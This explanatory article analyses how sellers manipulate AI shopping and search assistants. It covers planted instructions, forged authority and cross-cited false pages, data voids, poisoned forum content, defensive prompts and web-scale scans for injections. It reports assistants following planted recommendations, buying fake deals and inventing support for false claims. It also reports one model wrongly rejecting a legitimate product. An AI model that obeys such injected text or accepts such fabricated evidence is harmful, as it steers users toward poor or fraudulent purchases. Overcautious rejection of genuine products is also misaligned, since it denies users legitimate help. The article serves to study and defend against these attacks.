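| Opened the page but said it could not | Perplexity |
| Never opened the page | ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI |

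Eight of the twelve assistants had a real opportunity to follow the instruction, and one of them did. It would be misleading to count the other four as having resisted, because three never saw the instruction and Perplexity gave no answer based on the page, although its suggested follow-up questions repeated some of the page's content.

Mistral first gave a reasonable summary that included the reviewers' complaints about the battery. It then added a note calling the earbuds the best available, followed by the code. An attentive user might have been suspicious, because the praise contradicted the summary and the code was a meaningless string of characters. A planted recommendation that fitted the rest of the answer would be harder to notice.

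The test was very small, with two runs for Perplexity and one for every other assistant. An assistant that follows such instructions in one conversation out of five would pass a single run 80% of the time, so the seven that passed may not be reliably safe. The testers also deliberately made the instruction obvious, supplied the page themselves and gave the assistants no competing products. Chen and colleagues studied endorsement much more systematically, with 13 models.

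Still, the three warnings matter to anyone considering this. If Tarnwell's sentence produces a recommendation in some answers and a warning about Tarnwell in others, the company has to weigh the extra sales against the damage to its reputation. An attack success rate doesn't measure that damage, because warnings and ordinary refusals both count simply as failures.

### Why every seller might do it, and why all of them would lose

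Nestaas and colleagues also studied what happens when several sellers manipulate the same assistant. They asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend a product from four competing listings and varied how many of the listings contained an instruction. Sellers generally had an incentive to add one, whether or not their competitors had. But when all four did, the assistants recommended the products less often than when none did.

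Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Tarnwell and Aldermere each decide every month whether to manipulate assistants, and earn the invented payoffs below. Tarnwell's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Aldermere holds back | Aldermere manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnwell holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Tarnwell manipulates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Aldermere holds back, Tarnwell earns 5 by manipulating and 3 by holding back. If Aldermere manipulates, Tarnwell earns 1 by manipulating and 0 by holding back. Tarnwell does better by manipulating in both cases, and the same is true of Aldermere. So both manipulate and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by holding back. Payoffs fall when both manipulate because an assistant that reads conflicting instructions may recommend neither filter, and users may stop trusting its advice.

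Some models fit this pattern more closely than others. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained instructions. If an assistant always did that, a second manipulator would gain nothing by adding instructions, and this would no longer be a strict prisoner's dilemma. In the plugin tests, once several competitors had manipulated their descriptions, Claude 3 Opus went back to the plugin that covered many outlets or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored that plugin and kept choosing among the competitors' plugins, though it chose them less often overall.

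### Restraint in repeated play

Companies that compete month after month have a reason to hold back from manipulation, because a competitor can retaliate. Suppose Tarnwell and Aldermere both hold back until one manipulates, and then both manipulate forever. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit next month. It is near 1 for a company that cares a great deal about its future and near 0 for one that expects to shut down soon.

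If Tarnwell always holds back, its total payoff is 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). If it manipulates now, it earns 5 this month and 1 in every later month, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is what Tarnwell gains this month by breaking the truce, and the denominator is the difference between its payoffs from manipulating alone and manipulating alongside Aldermere. Tarnwell does better by holding back at δ = 0.8 (15 versus 9) and by manipulating at δ = 0.3 (about 5.4 versus 4.3).

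A high enough δ makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, since both companies will still manipulate if each expects the other to do so every month. The δ required also depends on the form of retaliation. If Aldermere retaliates for only one month and both companies then return to holding back, Tarnwell compares 3 + 3δ with 5 + 0δ over the two months. Tarnwell then holds back only if its δ is at least 2/3, so this milder punishment deters only more patient companies.

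### What costs and detection change

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, developed this repeated game in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Hu replaces the fixed payoffs with ones that depend on how often manipulation works and what it costs. Two sellers of identical goods share a market worth 1 in each period. A manipulation succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*. If only one seller succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market whose value has fallen to β, a number below 1, because the answers have become worse. Under permanent retaliation, restraint requires

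δ ≥ (*p* − 2*c*)/(*p* + (1 − β)*p*²).

Higher manipulation costs make restraint easier, but the effect depends on whether the seller pays them repeatedly. With a success rate of 60%, β = 0.4 and a cost of 0.04 in every period, restraint requires a discount factor of at least 0.64. Raising the recurring cost to 0.1 lowers this threshold to 0.49. If the seller pays the 0.04 only once, the threshold rises to 0.71 because later manipulation is free. A one-time cost therefore mainly deters sellers who care little about the future.

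The real cost of an attempt may be small. Hu notes that Pfrommer and colleagues spent roughly $15, $50 and $450 on their experiments with different model providers. For a group of search questions that brings in between $1,000 and $100,000 of gross profit per period, those sums correspond to values of *c* from 0.00015 to 0.45. This range is too wide to support a firm conclusion, but the cost could be negligible for a popular product.

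Hu finds that making manipulation less successful can encourage it. In the table, the recurring cost is fixed at 0.04 and β at 0.4.

| Success rate of manipulation | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54 |
| 60% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.59 |

Sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 can sustain a truce against manipulation when attempts succeed 90% of the time, but not when a partial defence has reduced the rate to 60%. At 90%, both sellers would usually succeed once the truce collapsed, and the damage to the market would make retaliation very costly for them. At 60%, both would succeed less often, so the threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent. A defence that reduces the rate to 20% makes the truce sustainable again, because a seller would then gain little by breaking it.

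Sellers may also be able to choose how effective their manipulation is. With the same cost and β, a seller with a discount factor of 0.6 would do best with a success rate of about 56%. A defence that limits success to 60% wouldn't affect this seller, and the limit would have to fall to about 26% before the seller would do better by not manipulating results. Hu calls the range of limits that have no effect a "futile defense region". If weak attempts cost almost nothing, even a very low success rate may not deter sellers.

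These calculations assume that each seller learns at the end of every period whether the other manipulated. Hu acknowledges that real sellers usually see only public signs, such as rankings, citations, visitor numbers and changes in the assistant's answers. If Aldermere's filter disappears from an assistant's recommendations, Tarnwell may have planted an instruction, or the assistant may have answered differently this time. The instruction could also be on a page with no visible connection to Tarnwell. Aldermere might therefore miss a real manipulation or retaliate against an innocent competitor, which would make restraint harder to sustain than calculated.

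When sellers differ, whether restraint lasts depends on the one with the most to gain from manipulating, which may have lower costs, a higher success rate or less concern for the future. For example, a company that plans to leave the market next month can end a truce that the others would have kept. Hu therefore suggests that platforms focus monitoring on the sellers most tempted to manipulate, and combine technical defences with measures that raise the cost of manipulation, such as closer review of pages with repeated suspicious edits.

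Hu doesn't test this theoretical model against the behaviour of real sellers. In the model, the search company never responds to what the sellers do. Users appear only as a market for the sellers to divide, so a truce counts as a success even if both sellers offer a poor filter.

### From a retrieved page to a purchase

Tarnwell gains a sale only if a search returns its page, the assistant follows the instruction, and the user acts on the advice. The main experiments measured only whether the assistant followed the instruction.

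Pfrommer and colleagues assumed that the search had already selected the manipulated page, though they report preliminary evidence that their additions did not greatly change how a search system would represent the page's content. Nestaas and colleagues found that their invented products ranked too low to appear for ordinary questions, so they named the products and the website in their own questions. They acknowledge that real users are unlikely to ask this way. Search Engine World skipped the search and pasted in the link.

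Getting a page into the results, and near the top, may be the harder task. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested ordinary edits meant to make a page more appealing to a model, such as adding statistics or improving the style. These edits mostly had little effect, while a page's position among the retrieved documents had a much larger effect on how early the answer cited it. They did not test planted instructions, which can have large effects. But a small manufacturer whose page rarely appears in searches would gain little from planting an instruction, because assistants would seldom read it.

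In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied whether users follow an assistant's product recommendations. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to each choose a book from a real catalogue, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book in four of the conditions.

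| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in the assistant's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| The assistant actively persuaded the user | 61.2% |
| The assistant persuaded the user and concealed its intent | 40.7% |

Random choice would have produced about 20%. Placing sponsored books first in the assistant's list had little more effect than placing them near the top of a search page, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is a reason for caution about the rankings Pfrommer and colleagues measured, because moving a product to first place may change few purchases unless the assistant also argues for it. The comparison isn't exact, since the books appeared in a swipeable row rather than in a written answer.

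Persuasion had a large effect, and few people could identify it. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were really sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored 0. The average was 17.9% with open persuasion and 9.5% when the assistant concealed its intent.

The persuasion came from standing operator-level instructions, which the model could follow throughout the conversation. A sentence on a web page lacks that authority and might produce only one favourable line. The stakes were also low, since most participants in every condition took one dollar when the researchers offered it in place of their book. Someone buying a water filter might check the advice more carefully, or rely on it more because they know little about filters.

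An example with invented numbers combines the three steps. Suppose searches return Tarnwell's page for 5% of relevant questions, the planted sentence raises the recommendation rate by 35 percentage points when the assistant reads it, and 60% of the additional recommendations lead to a purchase that would not otherwise have happened. The sentence then produces an extra sale in 0.05 × 0.35 × 0.6 = 1.05% of relevant questions. Most users would never encounter the manipulation, but a million relevant questions would bring Tarnwell about 10,500 extra sales.

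## Commands compared with false evidence

Tarnwell could also pursue those sales by publishing an invented laboratory report in which its filter removes more lead than any other. Instead of telling a model what to do, as a command does, false evidence gives it apparent reasons to do it. An assistant can refuse Tarnwell's command without knowing anything about water filters, because Tarnwell has no authority to give one. It can't dismiss the laboratory report on those grounds, because an assistant comparing filters for a user should consult such reports.

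The with-and-without comparison can separate the effect of a command from the effect of false evidence if the tester changes one thing at a time. Suppose an assistant recommends Tarnwell in 20 of 100 runs when the company's page is honest. When the tester adds a command, the number rises to 21. When the tester removes the command and replaces the true figure for lead removal with an invented one, the number rises to 55. The invented figure adds 35 percentage points, but a developer who measured only obedience to commands would miss this and call the assistant safe.

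An assistant that ignores every command can therefore still be badly misled, even if it reasons carefully. If the user cares most about lead and Tarnwell's page falsely reports the best figure, an assistant that reasons correctly will recommend Tarnwell. In the *New York Times* demonstration, Bing Chat instead received a command and then looked for reasons.

### The SearchGEO experiment

Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of manipulation with a framework called SearchGEO. They wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplement to take or which password manager to use. For each question they chose a product or service to promote and invented its brand, so that no model could already know it. Thirteen models answered every question seven times, once with ordinary search results and once with each of six manipulations, for a total of 308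 answers per model.

The researchers simulated the searches by giving each model stored Google results in which they had replaced either the top entry or the top three. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each answer recommended the promoted product, counting recommendations that came with a disclaimer, such as advice to consult a professional. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the 13 models tested, but Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with all of its verdicts in a sample the researchers checked.

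With ordinary results, none of the 572 answers recommended the promoted product, so the baseline *r*₀ is zero and the attack success rate equals the effect of the manipulation.

| What the manipulated results contained | Average success, 13 models | Highest for any one model |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden command | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search summary that did not match its page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
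| One page with forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that appeared to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A forged authority and other pages citing it | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The top two rows give the cleanest comparison because their hidden text was in the same places on identical-looking pages. On Gemini 3 Flash, commands succeeded in 2.3% of cases and false evidence in 18.2%. This model accounts for most of the gap between the two averages, and ten of the other twelve models scored zero or 2.3% on both.

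The much larger gap between 0.3% and 37.2% has several causes. The more successful manipulations used visible text, and some used three pages instead of one, so they differ from the hidden commands in more than content. Chen and colleagues also didn't test visible commands. Still, the results are very different from those of Pfrommer and colleagues in 2024, whose planted instructions moved products most of the way up the rankings. Models from 2026 seem to be good at ignoring hidden commands but much worse at discounting false evidence.

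The choice of model mattered more than the subject of the question or the type of manipulation.

| Model | Overall | Apparent agreement | Authority with cross-citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
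| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

The overall rates give equal weight to all six manipulations, including the three that rarely worked. Across the other three, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the promoted product 55% of the time.

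The models at the top of the table resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and answered from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.36 searches per question, which Chen and colleagues take to suggest that it relied on what it had learned in training. That works for established password managers, but it would be a weakness for questions about a filter that went on sale last month. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most, at 4.90 times per question, and did worse than either.

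Success rates also varied by subject. Averaged over all the models, a forged authority with cross-citation succeeded in 65.7% of cases in consumer technology, 42.0% in law, 23.1% in health and 18.2% in finance.

An answer can also move towards the manipulator's goal without recommending the product. Chen and colleagues scored this movement on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the answers that withstood cross-cited authority, 15.0% still moved by at least 0.3 from the same model's answer to the clean results, compared with 2.5% of those that withstood hidden commands. Each comparison uses only one clean answer, so some of this movement is probably ordinary variation, but variation alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

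A model also can't reliably catch the problem by reviewing its own work. On the consumer-technology questions, an outside model gave misled answers an average credibility score of 0.30 out of 1, while the models that had written those answers gave them 0.61.

### Why agreement persuades

Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash further to see why agreement was so effective. The success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single source or changing the position of three false pages within the results made almost no difference.

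A sensible reader would behave similarly, up to a point. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that Tarnwell's filter removes the most lead, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an honest reviewer is three times as likely to praise the filter if it does. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this factor for each independent review:

- If three reviewers tested the filter separately, the odds become 27 to 9, or a probability of 75%.
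- If one reviewer tested it and the other two repeated the result, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%.
- If Tarnwell wrote all three reviews, the praise would have appeared whether or not the filter was any good, and the probability stays at 10%.

Gemini 3 Flash correctly gave no extra weight to exact repetition, but it wrongly treated sources that looked different as independent. Pages that cite each other should raise doubts about their independence, because a review that cites a study and a forum post that cites both may add no evidence to the original study. Instead, such pages made the false claim more persuasive to most of the 13 models.

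### A defensive prompt and its side effects

Chen and colleagues gave three of the weaker models an extra standing instruction to examine sources, look for independent confirmation and treat everything from the web as potentially hostile. They based it on guidance from OWASP, an organisation that publishes advice on software security. Separately, they ran the models inside OpenClaw, a personal-assistant program, with its usual settings nearly unchanged.

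| Model | No defence | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models, but unevenly. It completely stopped hidden false evidence on Gemini 3 Flash, yet that model accepted cross-cited authority slightly more often with the prompt (68.2%) than without it (65.9%). OpenClaw's settings raised the rate at which Gemini 3 Flash accepted a single forged authority from 27.3% to 59.1%, but lowered it for the other two models. An operator would therefore have to test its own combination of model and software.

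Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most robust model in the main experiment, made false rejections in an additional test. Chen and colleagues asked it about "skills", add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities, for ten tasks in OpenClaw. Given ordinary, unmanipulated search results, Claude denied in eight cases that OpenClaw or the relevant kind of skill was legitimate, and it gave a useful answer in none of the ten. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer all ten times.

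The models' positions reversed when the researchers added three false sources promoting an invented skill. Claude recommended the skill in none of the ten cases. GPT-5.4-mini gave the command for installing it in all ten, and GPT-5.5 did no better.

An assistant that rejected every unfamiliar product would have a perfect attack success rate of zero but be useless for finding new ones. Claude was more selective. It made no false rejections in small checks on another agent system and eight ordinary developer tools, or in four OpenClaw tasks after the researchers changed them so that the agent would only read information. But its caution about OpenClaw hurt a genuine product, and a tester who measured only attack success would have missed this.

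### Getting false pages into the results

The SearchGEO percentages describe what happens once the false pages are in the search results. Chen and colleagues assume that the manipulator has already got them there, and they forced the first search for every question to return those pages.

Guerra and colleagues left this step to real search systems. They invented 56 topics with little or no existing coverage, known as data voids, and published a page about each on the live web. One page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red. The researchers kept the topics harmless and took the pages down afterwards. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which produced 504 answers.

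The false content, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of the answers. The 15 pages that the researchers had deliberately made hard to find never appeared, and the rate for the other 41 was 42%. Only 26.8% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning about it, so about 22% of all 504 answers repeated it without one. Asking a sceptical question helped a little, with warnings in 41% of the answers that repeated the content, compared with 16% for a neutral question.

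Every question named the invented topic. The 31% therefore applies to people who have already heard the false claim and want to check it, which is a bad time for an assistant to confirm it. Someone asking a general question about aircraft safety would be very unlikely to come across the page about red planes.

A manipulator can add text to a page that search engines already favour, which avoids the difficulty of getting a new page noticed. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech examined this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). Deep-research agents run many searches and write a long report with citations. Across 176 questions in 11 subject areas, the researchers found that the same few forum threads, videos and wiki pages came up repeatedly, so running many searches may protect the agents less from a single bad page than one might expect. Pages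 that the public can write or edit made up 17% to 23% of what three open research systems retrieved.

The researchers posted nothing. They intercepted search results on their way to the agent and added a short promotional comment. If *E* is the event that the altered text reaches the agent and *M* is the event that the final report mentions the promoted product, then

Pr(*M*) = Pr(*E*) × Pr(*M* | *E*).

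When the agent received an altered search summary, it mentioned the product in 38% to 51% of reports. This is a conditional rate, Pr(*M* | *E*), like the SearchGEO percentages. The chosen page reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs. Multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together puts the overall rate somewhere between 22% and 39%. When the agent read whole discussion threads, in which the planted text was at most 4% of the total, the conditional rate was still 30% to 53%.

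A mention is weaker than an endorsement, although in one published example the agent's report called an invented restaurant "highly recommended". Zhang and colleagues also simulated an attack on 460 risky questions about dietary supplements, and a single altered page led agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. They tried excluding public comments, filtering what the agent read and filtering what it wrote, but none of these stopped the attack without making the reports worse. They could not test the commercial products from OpenAI and Google without putting false content on the real web. Google's Gemini Deep Research does read public pages, which accounted for 12.1% of its citations, but that figure doesn't measure how easily false content would affect its reports.

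### One polluted page, and a conflict between studies

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested how few false pages it takes to get a model to recommend an invented brand. They collected search results, mostly in Chinese, for 225 products in 15 categories, and altered stored copies to praise an invented brand in place of a real one. The pages contained no instructions. Each of 12 models received ten pages and recommended a product.

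With one altered page at the top of the results, the models named the invented brand in 2% to 27% of cases. With the top three pages altered, they named it in 13.3% to 73.8%. More than half of the recommendations that included the invented brand ranked it first.

Some of these findings contradict those of Chen and colleagues. The table compares the four models that appear in both studies, using the conditions in which three false pages supported the same product.

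| Model | Chen and colleagues | Luo and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.3% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 51.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 49.8% |

The two rankings are in almost exactly opposite order. The type of evidence is a more likely explanation than language, because most models stayed within ten points of their Chinese results when Luo and Chen repeated part of their test in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted SearchGEO by spotting pages that looked coordinated, and there was less to spot when Luo and Chen had changed only the brand in a genuine review. The models in SearchGEO could also search again, while Luo and Chen gave theirs a fixed set of pages. Either ranking alone is a poor basis for choosing an assistant.

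The two studies also found different effects from sceptical instructions. Luo and Chen told models to be careful with unfamiliar brands and to look for agreement between sources, and the average rate of false recommendations rose by 10.5 points. For Gemini 3 Flash, which Chen and colleagues' prompt had helped, the rate rose by at least 30 points. Luo and Chen think the warning made models pay attention to a name they would otherwise have ignored. They also found that the warning did the most harm to models that had been doing well. This may explain the conflict, since Gemini 3 Flash did well in their test and badly in SearchGEO.

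Reasoning had a similar effect. Turning it on made two smaller models 9 and 18 points more likely to recommend the invented brand. But when models identified and rejected the brand, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they recommended it. A little reasoning seems to lead models to accept the false evidence, and they seem to need much more to reject it.

Prior knowledge offered better protection. Luo and Chen asked six models to suggest brands without any search results. The more the models' lists of real brands overlapped in a category, the less often false pages misled them (a correlation of −0.65). Three altered pages misled the models an average of 23% of the time for phones and computers, 30% for home appliances and 82% for restaurants. So shoppers are most exposed when the model has the least prior knowledge of what they're asking about, which is also when a search is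 most useful.

Fooled models sometimes added support of their own, so a user would have seen more apparent evidence than the manipulator had supplied. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended a made-up screen protector and said it was popular in technical communities, though the altered pages contained no such claim.

Stricter filters again reject legitimate brands. Allowing only brands that a model would have suggested without searching removed 95% of the invented brands, but also 68% of legitimate recommendations. Requiring a brand to appear on at least four of the ten pages removed 90% of the invented brands and 63% of legitimate recommendations. A small, honest manufacturer could easily fail both tests.

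### A hot-dog champion and fake shops

Thomas Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes a much simpler test, which he carried out for the BBC in February 2026. He published an article on his personal website claiming to be the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a contest that never took place. Within about a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had acted on a tip that publishing a blog post could be enough to do this.

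This is one page about one subject, so it gives no success rate. The subject was also a data void, since nobody else had ever ranked journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. Later that month, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* posted an answer in which Grok named Germain as the champion but explained that he had made the contest up. News coverage of the hoax had given assistants better evidence. That evidence would not have corrected an assistant that was obeying a command.

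Fake shops are a more serious case. In November 2026, the company Podqi published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked them where to buy products from about 151 brands, whether those brands shipped abroad, and what their regional websites were. Podqi checked 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These sites impersonated real retailers, used the names of defunct ones or sold imitations.

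Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the user. Small brands fared worst, which fits Luo and Chen's finding about limited knowledge. Podqi observed real sites instead of planting its own, so its figures include the retrieval step that SearchGEO assumes. The figures don't show why a given site appeared. The owner of a fake shop wants to deceive human shoppers and may never have thought about AI assistants.

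Some assistants can now complete purchases. When an assistant pays by itself, the user loses the last chance to notice that something is wrong. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, sent nine models shopping 6,156 times with an obviously fake offer available, and only Claude Opus never bought it.

### Prompt injection, misinformation or spam?

People who study these cases don't agree on what to call them. In The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026), a search-optimisation expert named Sturm uses "prompt injection" for hidden instructions, which the article treats as a different method from Germain's blog post. Luo and Chen also distinguish polluted pages from prompt manipulation, because the pages contain no instruction and the resulting answer looks normal. Guerra and colleagues treat their experiment as disinformation research, a field in which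 researchers had described data voids in ordinary search engines years earlier. The title of the Schneier post describes Germain's hoax as poisoning training data. That is hard to reconcile with the timing, since developers don't retrain models overnight and a live search would explain the result.

One can reasonably argue that false evidence is a form of prompt injection. The manipulator uses the same route into the model's input and wants the same result as with a command, and the user who buys a poor filter is just as badly off whether Tarnwell lied to the assistant or gave it an order. A definition limited to commands can also make an assistant seem safer than it is. A developer could truthfully report that hidden commands succeed 0.3% of the time even though its assistant accepts a forged authority with supporting citations in a third of cases.

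An assistant can refuse any command from a web page, but this useful rule becomes less clear if the definition of injection also covers promotional claims. The assistant would then have to ignore every manufacturer's page, including accurate ones. It can identify false evidence only by checking claims against other information about the product.

The label also affects who has to act. Prompt injection is mainly a matter for model developers, who can train models to recognise commands and have evidently made progress. No single group is responsible for dealing with misinformation. Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?*, reports that Reddit responded to the Cornell research by saying it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns and may ask the owners of suspicious accounts to prove that they are human. The researchers replied, in effect, that moderators can't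 do it alone, because a few words in an ordinary comment are hard to notice, and that AI services need to get better at telling a casual remark from a reliable source. Guerra and colleagues doubt that this can be fully automated. Separating deliberate falsehood from an unusual or minority view may need human judgement.

Google treats the practice as spam, which makes the search engine responsible for stopping it. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* explains that Google's policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers, and that Google describes the new wording as a clarification of rules it already enforced. Search Engine Journal points out that nobody outside Google knows where it draws the line between earning a mention and manipulating results to get one. Removing spam also does little about a false claim that a respectable site publishes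 in good faith.

Chen and colleagues want the assistant itself to check evidence by tracking where claims come from and testing whether sources that agree are independent. They would extend basic checks to the cheaper models, so that people who pay less don't unknowingly get less protection. There is a good argument for giving assistants this responsibility even if false evidence is ordinary misinformation. A search engine that lists Tarnwell's invented report leaves readers to decide whether to believe it, but an assistant that recommends the filter has already made that decision for them.

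## What has been found in use on web pages and in links

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the manipulated text themselves. Khodayari and colleagues instead looked for injected instructions that other people had already put on the web.

They searched Common Crawl, a public archive that collects billions of web pages every month. From about half of the October 2025 collection, they got 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They added 3,346 captures from Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet.

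### Searching by keyword

The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of known injections and searched for those, because having a language model read more than a billion pages would have cost too much. They found 31,206 matches and reviewed all of them, partly by hand, treating near-identical cases as a group. Many were tutorials, news articles or code samples that discussed prompt injection without attempting it. In Common Crawl, the review eliminated 57% of the matches. Across all three sources, it left 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

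This number is a minimum, because a keyword search finds only the phrases on its list. It can miss less explicit instructions and those in languages other than English. It also misses text inside images, pages that require a login, and sites that show an instruction only to AI programs. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task with another, but the search method affects this figure because many of the search phrases describe that kind of instruction.

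Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar scan, which also searched Common Crawl for known phrases. Gemini then judged whether each passage looked out of place on its page, and people checked the results. Because both teams relied on the same archive and on lists of phrases, they miss many of the same cases, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may appear. For example, Common Crawl leaves out most social media. Google says that injections have appeared there and that it will cover them in a separate study.

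### How rare the injections are

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages in the Common Crawl data, or about 8 per million, and on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts, or about 11 per million. These base rates exclude the pages from Censys and Shodan, which the researchers retrieved because they matched the phrases. Including them would add injected pages without adding the ordinary pages they were selected from.

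If an assistant read 20 randomly chosen pages to answer each question, it would encounter one of these injections in about one question in 6,000. But a search doesn't choose pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher rates below 100,000th place, so an assistant that mostly reads well-known sites would encounter fewer. Some categories, including shopping sites and job boards, had elevated rates even in some of the more popular groups. Someone asking about water filters might therefore be more exposed than someone asking about air travel, where rates were comparatively low. Measuring the difference would require counting injections in the pages that assistants actually retrieve.

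### What the writers want

Most people who write these instructions aren't selling anything. The table shows how Khodayari and colleagues classified the injections from all three sources. One injection can have several purposes, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
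| Protecting personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the model's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The first three groups mainly reflect a conflict between site owners and the programs that copy their pages in bulk. A photographer who tells AI programs to output random numbers probably wants them to go away, rather than to influence what an assistant recommends.

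Reputation manipulation accounts for about 10% of the injections, on 139 hosts. These injections were on 1,257 pages, which would be only about one page per million even if all of them had come from Common Crawl. The categories within reputation manipulation overlap.

| What the writer wanted | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion of content or a product | 1,040 | 1,006 | 35 |
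| A citation | 542 | 541 | 2 |
| A positive review | 502 | 431 | 85 |
| Links that would help a site's search ranking | 346 | 184 | 10 |
| Favourable treatment of a job candidate | 48 | 40 | 23 |

Promotion and forced positive reviews are closest to Tarnwell's request for a recommendation. There are fewer forced reviews than promotions, but they appear on more than twice as many hosts, so more people may have thought of them independently.

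The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of judgement. On one host, the researchers found 1,262 injections telling assistants to send the user to a particular website. They must have classified at least some of these as something other than promotion, even though they look like promotion, because that category has only 1,040 cases. The person responsible might have been advertising the website or trying to get rid of bots.

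Google gave search optimisation its own category in its findings, which includes attempts to make assistants promote one business over others. Most of what it found was simple, but one longer text seemed to come from an automated search-optimisation product. If so, a business could buy planted promotion without anyone there needing to understand how it works.

Google also has a category for helpful guidance, such as when a site owner asks assistants to add relevant context to their summaries. Google considers this benign, but notes that the same kind of request could easily become malicious if the owner used it to spread misinformation or redirect users.

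### One site that claims to be the only trusted source

The clearest example of source blocking in the survey is a text that presents its page as the authority on a subject, tells models to trust no other source, and asks them to cite the page and feature it prominently. Khodayari and colleagues found it 541 times on 540 pages, all on one host, with the subject changing from page to page. Nestaas and colleagues tested a very similar claim on their own laboratory's GitHub page.

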